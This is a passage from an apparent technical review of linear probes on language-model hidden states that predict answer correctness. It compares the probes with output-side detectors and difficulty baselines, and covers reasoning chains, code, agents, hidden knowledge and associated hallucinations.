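The result on mathematics is more surprising, because the training data had no mathematical problems and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia direction had failed on word problems. Their models had to answer at once, whereas these models wrote out their working. A worked solution has no entities, so it was given the highest score of any of its tokens. That maximum tends to rise with length, and harder problems usually need longer solutions. Length can't easily explain the whole result, though, because token entropy scored in the same way reached only 0.69. For the smaller Llama model, semantic entropy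 did slightly better than the linear probe, at 0.852 against 0.845.

Probes with adapters also worked on text by other models. When one model processed another's answer, AUROC was typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on its own answers. A customer without access to a model's hidden states could therefore run the model's answers through an open model and probe that one instead. But the result suggests that much of the signal comes from the text and the monitoring model's knowledge rather than from information found only in the internal states of the model that wrote the answer.

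### What the label audit implies

All the scores on long answers depend on Claude's labels. Obeso and colleagues had a person check 50 entities, and the person agreed with Claude on 84% of them. Because the sample is so small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%.

They also rewrote passages from Wikipedia, planted 904 errors in them and ran the same labelling procedure. Claude caught 729 (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. It had not picked out the other 175 as entities. Missing errors of that kind doesn't count against a probe in the main results, because the researchers scored only the entities that Claude picked out.

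The false flags matter more. If 20 of 100 entities are wrong, then at the audited rates Claude would label about 16 of them as hallucinated, along with about 13 of the 80 correct ones. A perfect detector would give those 13 the same low score as the other correct entities, so its measured AUROC would be only about 0.78, lower than the probes' scores of 0.87 and 0.90.

Either Claude makes fewer false flags on real answers, or more of the entities are wrong than in this example, or the probes partly predict Claude's mistakes. The third explanation is plausible because entities labeled "Insufficient Information" were counted as hallucinated. An obscure but correct citation may be hard to find on the web, and a probe can learn that obscure citations tend to get this label. Obeso and colleagues also point out that real answers may be harder to check than Wikipedia passages, which would make false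 flags more common.

Relabelling 224 answers with Claude Opus 4 changed the AUROC by only about 0.01, so the two Claude models produce similar labels, but they could easily share the same errors. The reported figures are therefore good evidence that the probes predict what a web-based checker would flag, though it is less certain how well the probes detect false statements.

### Stopping an answer midway

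Scoring every token makes it possible to stop an answer before the model has finished it. Obeso and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Whenever a token scored above a threshold, the system halted the answer and replaced it with a reply such as "I don't know".

With the probe's threshold set at 0.5, Llama 3.3 70B attempted 19.1% of the questions, down from 76.1%, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. The probe removed 83% of the wrong answers, but also 55% of the right ones. The researchers consider this trade-off impractical for real use.

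### Intermediate answers in a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they give a final answer. Along the way, they often reach an intermediate answer, write something like "wait", check it and sometimes change it. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether each intermediate answer was correct.

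The researchers split each chain of reasoning wherever words such as "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new attempt, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash extract and grade the answer in each part. The probe took as input the last layer's hidden state at the end of the part. It could be a small neural network, but a linear probe was often good enough.

For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K word problems, 0.84 on the harder MATH problems and 0.67 on logic puzzles. For a 32-billion-parameter model, it exceeded 0.9 on AIME, a mathematics competition, but that test used only 104 intermediate answers from 25 problems.

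The probabilities were mostly reliable on familiar problems. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.03 on MATH. The gap was much larger on new material. A probe trained on logic puzzles ranked AIME answers with an AUROC of 0.81, but its probabilities were off by 0.31 on average. A probe trained on GSM8K had an AUROC of only 0.56 on logic puzzles.

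Zhang and colleagues also found some signal before the model had written the intermediate answer. On MATH, the probe's accuracy peaked at 79% and was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through each part. These accuracies are hard to interpret because about 77% of the intermediate answers were right, so always predicting "right" would be nearly as accurate as the probe at its peak.

They then used the probe to stop the reasoning as soon as an intermediate answer scored above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the 8-billion-parameter model wrote 24% fewer tokens and got 88.2% of the MATH problems right, compared with 88.6% without early stopping. At 0.9, it wrote 19% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe at a similar number of tokens. A score that measured only difficulty could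 also produce some of this reduction in tokens, by stopping early on easy problems.

Scoring each step, not just each intermediate answer, requires one vector per step. An average over the whole chain so far is a poor choice because each new step changes it less. If all steps are equally long, the fiftieth has a weight of only 2% in the average. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) identifies this as a systematic problem with averaging.

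*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* copied single hidden states from a chain of thought into a run where the model had to answer directly. Some of these states made the direct answer right even when the chain had ended in a wrong one. Linear probes predicted which states would do this with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B, over 25 tasks. A low correctness score at the end of a chain therefore doesn't mean that the model lacks the information to solve the problem.

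### Separating the attempt from the question

When a model attempts each question several times, a high AUROC can have two sources. The probe may distinguish good attempts from bad ones, or it may only distinguish easy questions from hard ones. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) separates the two:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

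Here $\lambda$ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both attempts are at the same question. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks, each attempted ten times. The model solved one task nine times and the other once. If each attempt's score is its task's failure rate, the 18 of the 100 right–wrong pairs that are within a task are all ties, and the score orders 81 of the other 82 correctly. The pooled AUROC is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988, or 0.90, although the score contains no information about any particular attempt.

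With one attempt per question, $\lambda$ is zero and the within-question part can't be measured. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) sampled several chains per question and found that correctness prediction was much worse when only chains for the same question were compared.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* made the same comparison early in the reasoning. A looped model runs its layers several times for each token. The study used Ouro-RLTT, which runs its 48 layers four times. The questions were synthetic logic puzzles in which the model had to decide from some facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown.

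The test used only the first 48 tokens of each answer, and excluded answers that had already stated a conclusion by then. The hidden states predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the same tokens. An earlier version of the test used all the text up to the final answer line, but 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion by that point, so the probe could have been checking an answer instead of predicting one.

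Much of that lead disappeared when the comparison accounted for question difficulty. On 1,164 new questions, a baseline of token probabilities and six facts about the question, such as its length and the number of rules, had an AUROC of 0.681. Hidden states alone had 0.683. Adding hidden states to the baseline raised its AUROC by 0.053 to 0.734, with an interval for the gain from −0.006 to 0.109. The baseline was demanding because one of the six facts was which option was correct, information a deployed system wouldn't have.

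The study tested the probe on 73 pairs of answers, each with one right and one wrong answer to the same question. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of the pairs (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. Question difficulty can't explain this result, because both answers in a pair respond to the same question.

This signal seems to reflect how soon the model will commit to an answer. In 78% of a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer came earlier than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the rest. A simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens did as well as the probe, so detecting the signal doesn't require hidden states.

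The result also may not generalize well. The probe ranked 53% of such pairs correctly on GSM8K and 57% on a related version of the model, and both intervals include 50%, the rate expected by chance. Once the model had finished four answers to a question, the early probe added no measurable improvement to a baseline that included their agreement, so its remaining advantage is that it is available sooner.

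### Predicting whether code will pass its tests

Code is easier to grade than prose because a computer can run it against tests. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* tested Qwen3 4B on 444 programming tasks and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt. The model's first attempt passed the tests on 40% of the tasks. A linear probe on the hidden states predicted which attempts would pass with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length.

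After the study subtracted the linear effect of length from the hidden states, the probe still had an AUROC of 0.842. The study estimated that effect only from the training tasks in each of 50 random splits, so the test tasks could not influence it. Three more flexible models of prompt length reached an AUROC of at most 0.657, so a curved relationship with length is unlikely to explain the probe's remaining performance.

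But length is only one sign of difficulty. The tasks ranged from easy to hard, so a classifier trained on the problem descriptions might also predict success well. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a predictor that reached 0.786 on a different set of programming tasks using only the problem description. The study also cut off each attempt after 1,024 tokens, so the probe may partly predict which problems need long programs.

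A probe of this kind could still help a developer decide which model should get a task. Qwen3 4B failed 266 tasks at first and solved only 20 of them in four further attempts, even with the error messages in the prompt. Sending low-scoring tasks straight to a stronger model would avoid most of these failed retries.

### Agents that work over many steps

Few studies have tested hidden-state probes on agents, models that take a series of actions with tools such as a browser or a code editor. The clearest positive results are for single actions. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, detected wrong tools and wrong parameters with up to 86.4% accuracy, using hidden states from the pass that produced the call. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) found that probes on middle layers could also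 detect types of tool-calling error that were absent from their training data. A tool call is short and can be graded on its own, so it is more like a trivia answer than a long task.

Predicting the outcome of a whole run is harder. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Doomed from the Start*, using three models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters in a crafting game and a simulated online shop. After each of the first six rounds, a linear probe estimated the risk of failure, and the system stopped the run if the risk was too high. With thresholds chosen to let 90% of successful runs finish, stopping early saved 25% to 60% of the tokens, depending on the model and environment. In the first round, a classifier based on the agent's visible behaviour and token probabilities was barely better than chance.

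The probe saves tokens, but this doesn't show that it recognises when a run is going wrong. The models attempted each task four or eight times, and a probe that only detected tasks the models couldn't solve could also save many tokens.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, using runs recorded for *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026). The agents had attempted each of 500 issues ten times. More than 99.9% of the pairs of successful and failed runs came from different issues, so the pooled AUROC almost entirely reflected comparisons between issues. When they compared runs on the same issue, early monitors of all kinds, including hidden-state probes, had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55.

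The hidden-state test could reliably detect only an AUROC above about 0.55, so a weaker signal may exist, but it would be too weak to act on. In simulations with a fixed token budget, stopping runs early helped only when the AUROC within an issue reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Choosing which issues to spend tokens on worked better.

In one collection of runs, predictions based on the agent's visible actions improved from an AUROC of 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty. In another collection, which covered a much wider range of tasks, they stayed at chance throughout. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) likewise found that, once the difficulty of the issue and the identity of the model were known, predictors based on coding agents' runs did not measurably improve predictions.

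A probe may also help an engineer find the step that caused an agent's run to fail. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) passes the finished transcript through a model, scores the hidden state at the end of every step and picks the highest-scoring step as the cause.

The hidden-state tests of whole runs used open models and covered predictions made within the first ten turns, so they provide little evidence about agents that work for hours. On current evidence, developers have more reason to use a score before a run, to decide whether an agent should attempt the task, than to rely on it as a warning during the run.

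## Testing what the probe adds to the question and the visible output

A correctness probe can have a high AUROC without adding any information beyond the question and the visible output. Suppose a model usually gets drug doses right for adults and wrong for children. A probe could score well just by detecting that a question is about a child, which the nurse's software could also do by searching for the patient's age. Or the model may write longer and vaguer answers when it is wrong, in which case a probe at the end of the answer may only detect length and vagueness that are already visible in the text.

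Such a probe can still be useful, but a developer might get the same result without access to the model's internals. The probe would also be weak evidence that the model's activations contain information about its errors that isn't in the question or the visible output.

Researchers have tested in three ways whether a probe adds information beyond the question and the visible output. They have trained probes on a different model's hidden states, added hidden states to a detector that already uses the output, and compared right and wrong answers to the same question.

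### Using another model's hidden states

If a probe only detects how hard a question is, it shouldn't matter much which model's hidden states it uses. Ashuach and colleagues tested this by training probes on one model's hidden states to predict whether another model would answer correctly. A probe that predicts Llama's results from Gemma's hidden states can use information about the question and about Gemma, but not about what happens inside Llama.

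The researchers used Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and an embedding model, which turns text into vectors and doesn't answer questions. The probes used activations at the last token of the question. For each model, they averaged AUROC over layers and compared the probe on the model's own hidden states with the best probe on any other model's hidden states.

On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states were almost no better than other models' hidden states at predicting whether its answers were correct. On factual questions, the difference for Llama and Qwen ranged from 0.002 in favour of their own hidden states to 0.012 against. Gemma's own hidden states were ahead by about 0.02, but they were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other models' results, so Gemma may simply represent questions better. In mathematics, no model's own hidden states had an advantage.

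This doesn't yet show that private information is absent, because the models tend to get the same questions right. Their correctness matched on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Suppose Llama and Gemma are both right or both wrong on 80 of 100 questions. A probe that perfectly detected whether Gemma would be right would also predict Llama's result on those 80, without any information about Llama.

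On the other 20 questions, exactly one of the two models is right, so this probe would be wrong about Llama every time. A probe that detected only general difficulty would do no better than chance, because difficulty doesn't determine which model will fail. To predict Llama's results on these questions, a probe needs information that distinguishes Llama from Gemma. Some of that could come from the question, for instance if Llama is better at geography. Both probes can pick this up because both are trained on Llama's results. Only Llama's hidden states can add information about how Llama processed the particular question, such as whether it recalled the fact.

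Ashuach and colleagues therefore compared the probes on the questions where the models disagreed, but still trained them on all the questions. If they had trained the probes only on disagreements, a probe on Gemma's hidden states could have learned to predict success for Llama whenever Gemma was likely to fail.

Each cell in the table gives the AUROC of the probe on a model's own hidden states minus the AUROC of the best probe on another model's hidden states, first for all questions and then for disagreements.

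| Questions | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka (facts) | 0.017 / 0.023 | 0.002 / 0.032 | −0.005 / 0.016 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 0.018 / 0.034 | 0.000 / 0.018 | −0.010 / 0.015 |
| HotpotQA (facts) | 0.021 / 0.025 | −0.012 / 0.020 | −0.007 / 0.015 |
| MATH | −0.006 / −0.010 | −0.005 / −0.011 | 0.000 / −0.004 |
| GSM1K (mathematics) | −0.025 / −0.035 | −0.014 / 0.012 | −0.011 / −0.060 |

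On factual questions where the models disagreed, a model's own hidden states predicted its correctness better than another model's did in all nine cases. The advantage of about 5% that Ashuach and colleagues report is a share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC. Gemma's lead of 0.034 on TriviaQA closes 6.8% of that distance, which implies AUROCs of about 0.53 and 0.50. The private signal therefore seems to be real, but even a model's own hidden states predict little on these questions.

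Averaging over layers probably understates the advantage, because the early layers show none. The advantage appeared around layers 10 to 15 and grew with depth, which fits the idea that it reflects whether the model has retrieved a fact. When the researchers used only the best layer, the advantage on factual disagreements was 0.03 to 0.08 for these three models.

Llama's own hidden states did better than both Gemma's hidden states and the embedding model. They could beat Gemma's without containing anything private, because any private information Gemma's hidden states contain about Gemma would mislead the probe where the two models disagree. That wouldn't explain why they also beat the embedding model, which has no answers of its own to mislead the probe.

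In mathematics, there was no consistent advantage even on disagreements. The result for MATH is fairly solid, with more than 2,500 disagreements for each pair of models, but GSM1K had only about 140 to 220. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that how hard a mathematical problem is depends on its structure, which any model can represent, while whether a model knows a fact depends on what that particular model has learned.

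Much of the signal on factual questions seems to come from the subjects they mention. Ashuach and colleagues also tested replacing each question with "This text discusses" followed by a list of the question's names and nouns. Probes on the hidden states for these lists kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' advantage over chance on the three factual datasets. On GSM1K, they did no better than chance, since a phrase such as "savings account" gives little indication of how hard a math problem is.

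All of these probes ran before the model had written anything, so the results don't rule out more private information at the answer tokens. But they suggest that a customer who wants to score questions in advance and can't access a model's hidden states could run the questions through an open model instead and predict correctness almost as well.

### Adding hidden states to a strong detector

Li and colleagues measured how much hidden states improve a detector that already uses the question and the output. They call the improvement the conditional gain:

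$$\Delta_H = \text{AUROC}(S^* + H) - \text{AUROC}(S^*)$$

Here $S^*$ is a detector built from output-side information, and $S^* + H$ is the same detector with hidden states added.

$S^*$ combines five blocks of information:

- the answer itself, such as the letter the model chose
- its form, such as its length
- its text
- signals from generation, including token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers
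- the prompt.

The researchers trained a logistic regression on each of the five blocks and another to combine their scores. They then trained a probe on hidden states from a layer about 70% of the way through the model and added its score as a sixth input to the combining regression. They left the rest of the detector unchanged.

The experiments tested Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In the table's multiple-choice rows, the text block includes the model's full response.

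| Task and model | Output-side only | Hidden states only | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open recall, Qwen | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Open recall, Llama | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

In open recall, the model had to give the catalogue identifier of an attack technique or a software weakness from its name and description. Hidden states alone predicted correctness very well, but adding them to the output-side detector barely improved it.

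That is partly because of how the task defines an error. An answer counted as wrong only if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist, so a real identifier for the wrong weakness counted as right. A classifier can learn which identifiers exist from the identifiers themselves, many of which appeared in both the training and the test data. For Qwen, the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983. Because the output was already so informative, the gain of 0.004 is weak evidence about ordinary factual questions.

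Multiple choice is a better test because the output leaves more to predict. For Llama, adding hidden states raised AUROC by 0.039 (interval 0.026 to 0.052), compared with 0.004 in open recall. This tenfold difference mostly reflects how much room for improvement there was, since hidden states closed about 14% of the remaining gap to a perfect AUROC in open recall and 16% to 17% in multiple choice.

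The gain from adding hidden states also depends heavily on what the detector already includes. When Li and colleagues removed the generation signals, Qwen's gain on multiple choice rose from 0.029 to 0.257 (both figures are for a version that used only the text of the chosen option). The gain rose only because the detector's score without hidden states fell from 0.820 to 0.568. Its score with them also fell, from 0.849 to 0.825. A researcher who had never tried the generation signals could report the larger gain in good faith.

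Including more text had the opposite effect. Llama usually explained its choices, and adding its full response to the detector's input cut the gain from 0.060 to 0.039. Qwen usually replied with a single letter, so its gain barely changed.

This output-side detector could have been slightly stronger, since for Qwen it scored 0.006 below the generation signals alone. This suggests that combining the blocks lost some information. Adding hidden states and the other blocks to the generation signals raised the score by about 0.023.

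A small gain can also result from a poor probe. When Li and colleagues replaced the linear probe on Qwen's hidden states with a small neural network, the gain on multiple choice fell from 0.029 to 0.0045, and its interval included zero. A developer who had tried only the neural network might have concluded that hidden states were useless.

### Comparing answers to the same question

When a probe scores two answers to the same question differently, the question's difficulty can't explain the gap. In the looped-model study, a probe on hidden states distinguished correct from incorrect answers to the same logic puzzle, but a classifier that used only the words did equally well.

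Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used such comparisons to measure whether models encode more facts than they express. For a given question $q$, they take every pair of a correct answer $a$ and a wrong answer $\tilde a$, and calculate the share of pairs in which a scoring method $S$ ranks the correct one higher:

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

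Here $\Omega$ is the set of pairs, and the term in the sum is 1 if the ranking is right and 0 otherwise. $K_q$ is essentially an AUROC within one question. Under their definition, a model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its hidden states has a higher average $K_q$ than any score based on its output probabilities.

The researchers used about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' manufacturers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, had a language model grade them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. A linear probe scored each answer from the hidden state after the model had read the question and that answer.

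They compared the probe with three scores based on the model's output. Two used the probability of generating the answer, one with an adjustment for length and one without. For the third, they showed the model the answer, asked whether it was correct and took the probability of the reply "True". This last score was always the best of the three.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The probability of generating the answer ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, the probability of "True" in five, and the probe in all eight.

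The probe did better than all three output-side scores for every model and type of question. On average, it did 40% better than the best output-side score in relative terms. If that score ranked 50% of the pairs correctly, the probe would rank 70% correctly. The relative gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B and 48% for Mistral 7B, but only 14% for Llama 3 8B. In a smaller test on Qwen3 32B, it was 12.5%.

For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues consider this an extreme case of hidden knowledge. The result goes further than the earlier finding by Orgad and colleagues, whose probes could pick out a correct answer only if it was among the model's sampled answers.

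The practical benefit was much smaller than 40%. The model's usual answer was right 21.2% of the time on average. Choosing the answer that the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, compared with 22.3% for choosing the most probable answer and 22.0% for the most common one. A perfect scorer would have reached 44.3%. Ranking most pairs correctly isn't enough, because the choice is wrong if even one wrong answer outscores every right one.

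### The dispute over hidden knowledge

The definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to do better than every possible output-side score, but Gekhman and colleagues tested three. They also trained the probe on labelled answers, but not the output-side scores. No subject or answer appeared in both the training and test questions, so the probe couldn't have memorised the facts. It could still have learned what a good answer to this type of question looks like, and a classifier trained on output-side signals might learn some of that too.

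Armstrong and colleagues also report a large gap, but they compared hidden states with a weak output-side score, the model's own probabilities. Their correctness direction was much better at choosing among multiple-choice options, raising Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on science questions from 48% to 80%.

Much of that advantage could come from how the researchers obtained the model's own choice. They used cloze scoring, which gives the model the question followed by a single option, never all the options together. Each option's score is the probability the model assigns to its words, adjusted for length.

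Cloze scoring is a poor measure of what a model knows, because an option's probability depends on how common its wording is as well as on whether it is right. A stricter test would show the model all the options, each labeled with a letter, and use the probability of each letter. The model could then compare the options, and their wording would matter less. Without such a test, the 32-point gap is weak evidence that the hidden states contain knowledge the model fails to express.

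A similar doubt applies to Gekhman and colleagues' results, which already depended heavily on how the model was asked. For Llama, the probe beat the probability of generating an answer by much more than it beat the probability of "True". All of their output-side scores judge one answer at a time. It would be useful to show the model its own candidate answers as a lettered list and see how much of the 40% gap remains. The gap might shrink, although Gemma's is 57%, which is a lot for a change of format to explain.

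Li and colleagues included the probabilities of the answer letters in their multiple-choice detector. Adding hidden states still improved its error predictions, but only by about 0.03 to 0.04 AUROC.

Armstrong and colleagues' largest improvements were on TruthfulQA, at 38 to 52 points across five models. Large improvements are plausible on this benchmark because a model may give a high probability to a popular misconception. But they required fitting the direction to labelled examples from TruthfulQA. In the three smallest models, a direction fitted to science questions improved on cloze scoring by only 5 to 13 points on TruthfulQA, compared with 38 to 45 points for one fitted to TruthfulQA. Some of the larger improvement could come from learning the wording of the benchmark's true answers.

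The direction did not help when the model wrote its own answers. Armstrong and colleagues used it to choose among five generated answers to each trivia question. Accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's usual answer and 46.7% for picking a correct answer whenever one of the five was correct. They attribute the lack of improvement to the format of the answers, which were longer and more varied than those used to fit the direction.

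### Correctness and refusal in small models

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, from November 2026, compared probes of the hidden state at the prompt's last token with classifiers that used only the question. The strongest of these classifiers used the question's length, keywords and subject area, and whether the fact was well known, obscure or more recent than the model's training data.

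On the study's own set of 784 questions, hidden states made predictions of whether Qwen3 1.7B answered correctly at most 3 percentage points more accurate. For obscure facts, the probe was 2.5 points less accurate than the classifier.

Refusals were much easier to predict. Among the questions that Qwen didn't answer correctly, the probe was 7.4 points better than the best question-only classifier at predicting whether Qwen would refuse or give a wrong answer. For Gemma 2 2B, the difference was 16.3 points. According to the study, this is because refusing is the model's own decision, so its late hidden states must encode that decision, while the correctness of an answer also depends on facts outside the model.

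The refusal signal is less useful than those figures suggest, because it adds little to the visible output. Qwen's refusals nearly always began with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", and the probe's direction corresponded closely to the word "as". The probe was therefore mostly predicting the model's next word. Software that waits for the first few words can usually detect a refusal without the probe. Pushing hidden states strongly along this direction made nearly every reply begin like a refusal, but only about 30% were refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer.

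The weak result for correctness doesn't hold for every small model. On PopQA and TriviaQA, two public sets of factual questions, hidden states improved predictions by 24.9 and 21.3 points for Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 points for Qwen3 1.7B. The study counted refusals as incorrect, and Llama refused far more often than Qwen, but most of Llama's improvement remained when the study excluded refusals (20.8 and 17.7 points).

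Size doesn't seem to explain Llama's lead, because a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters did little better than the smaller one. The study suggests that the reason is Llama's training, which included a stage that taught it to refuse questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly. This is a reasonable guess, but the models differ in many other ways. The question-only classifiers were also simple. Ashuach and colleagues compared a model's hidden states with those of other large models, which represent a question far better than its length and keywords do. Llama's lead might be much smaller against such a baseline.

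### What a small gain is worth

An AUROC gain of 0.039 means that the detector correctly orders about four more of every 100 pairs of right and wrong answers. Suppose the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, and the software flags the riskiest answers for checking. For Llama's multiple-choice results, a cut-off that flags 10% of the right answers would catch about 40% of the errors if the detector doesn't use hidden states and 48% if it does. Llama got about 19% of these questions wrong, so adding the probe would catch roughly 14 more errors per 1,000 questions with no increase in false alarms.

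On the open-recall task, Llama's gain was 0.004 and errors were rarer, so the same calculation gives about one more error caught per 2,000 answers.

Either gain may be worth having, because running the probe takes almost no compute, whereas Li and colleagues' multiple-choice detector needed six answers to each question. A probe mainly requires access to the model's hidden states and graded answers to train on. A trained output-side detector also needs graded answers.

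A probe can therefore be a useful replacement for sampling even when combining the two adds little to sampling alone. On multiple choice, Qwen's hidden states alone had an AUROC of 0.829, slightly higher than the 0.822 of the full output-side detector, which used six answers. Without generation signals, the text and the prompt reached only 0.568, and adding hidden states raised this to 0.825.

This comparison is somewhat too favourable to the probe, because Li and colleagues removed the token probabilities together with the agreement between samples. Token probabilities come from the same pass as the hidden states and take just as little computation to obtain. A developer deciding whether to add a probe should compare it with a detector that uses the text and these probabilities, and then check whether sampling improves the result enough to justify the extra computation.

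Checking what the probe adds takes more graded answers than training it does. With 1,750 questions, the 95% interval for Qwen's gain was about 0.02 wide. With a quarter as many, it would be about twice as wide. That might be enough to show that a measured gain of 0.03 is above zero, but not whether the true gain is closer to 0.01 or 0.05.

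## Confident errors and changes of domain, context or model

A correctness probe can do well on average but catch one kind of error poorly. This matters most for confident errors, the wrong answers that a model gives consistently and with high probability, because token probabilities and repeated sampling tend to miss them too. A probe can also get worse when the questions change, when someone adds text to the prompt, or when the developer updates the model.

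### Wrong answers built on real associations

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, divide wrong answers into two kinds according to how the model produces them. They call the first kind unassociated hallucinations. In their example, the prompt is "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", and a model with no information about her may write "Portland" because it is a plausible city.

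The second kind is an associated hallucination. Given "Barack Obama was born in the city of", a model may write "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu" because it has learned a strong link between Obama and Chicago, where he lived and worked for years.

Cheang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. Llama got 3,506 right. To sort the errors, the researchers blocked attention from the person's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much this changed the model's probabilities for the next token. They counted an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Of Llama's errors, 1,406 (16%) were associated and 7,381 were unassociated. Of Mistral's, 14% were associated.

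They then tested how well several signals separated each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives AUROC.

| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
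| Agreement among five answers | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the hidden-state probe for Llama caught 87% of the unassociated errors and wrongly flagged 7.5% of correct answers. For associated errors, it caught 60% and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers.

The hidden states suggest why. When a model knows little about a person, little information about that person reaches the last token, and its hidden state mostly reflects the wording of the prompt. At layer 25 of Llama, the hidden states for unassociated errors were therefore still fairly similar to one another, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 (1 means that two vectors point the same way). The average was about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated errors, because information specific to each person had moved the vectors apart. A probe can detect when this information is missing, but it is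 present for associated errors just as it is for correct answers.

Associated errors are also more common in answers about famous people. Cheang and colleagues grouped people by how often their Wikipedia pages are viewed. For the least popular group, 1% of Llama's answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the most popular group, 14% were associated and 34% unassociated, so associated errors made up about 29% of all errors. If users mostly ask about well-known subjects, a test set full of obscure ones will make a probe look better than it is in use.

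The overall AUROC can hide this, because it is a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{all}} = \pi\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{assoc}} + (1-\pi)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{unassoc}}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of errors that are associated. With Llama's 16%, scores of 0.69 and 0.93 combine to 0.89. The combined score is only a rough guide, since the two scores come from separately trained probes. A developer seeing 0.89 would probably be satisfied, although the probe would rank almost a third of the pairs containing an associated error in the wrong order.

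Fine-tuning the model to refuse had the same problem. After Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline questions that had led to unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind. But it declined only 28% of questions that had led to associated errors, slightly below its 29.5% refusal rate on questions it had answered correctly. Training it on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for those questions to only 33%.

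### Recall or truth

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether its output is true. Their results are good evidence that probes like theirs miss many associated errors, but weaker evidence that hidden states contain no signal that could reveal those errors.

One reason is that the sorting procedure creates some of the overlap. An error counts as associated only if the model relied on the name more than it did for the average correct answer, so these errors must resemble correct answers to some extent. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for their attention results, but point out that changing the hidden states directly, at the name or at the last token, also affected correct answers and associated errors in similar ways. This is some further evidence of overlap, but it is not a fully independent check because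 those hidden states are part of the same route from name to answer.

The probe also did better than chance on associated errors, with an interval of 0.66 to 0.72 for Llama. This could be a weak signal of truth, or the probe could be detecting the type of question. For example, the model might get birth dates right more often than mothers' names, and the probe might detect which one the prompt asks for. The researchers used the hidden state from the last layer, which is often not the best one.

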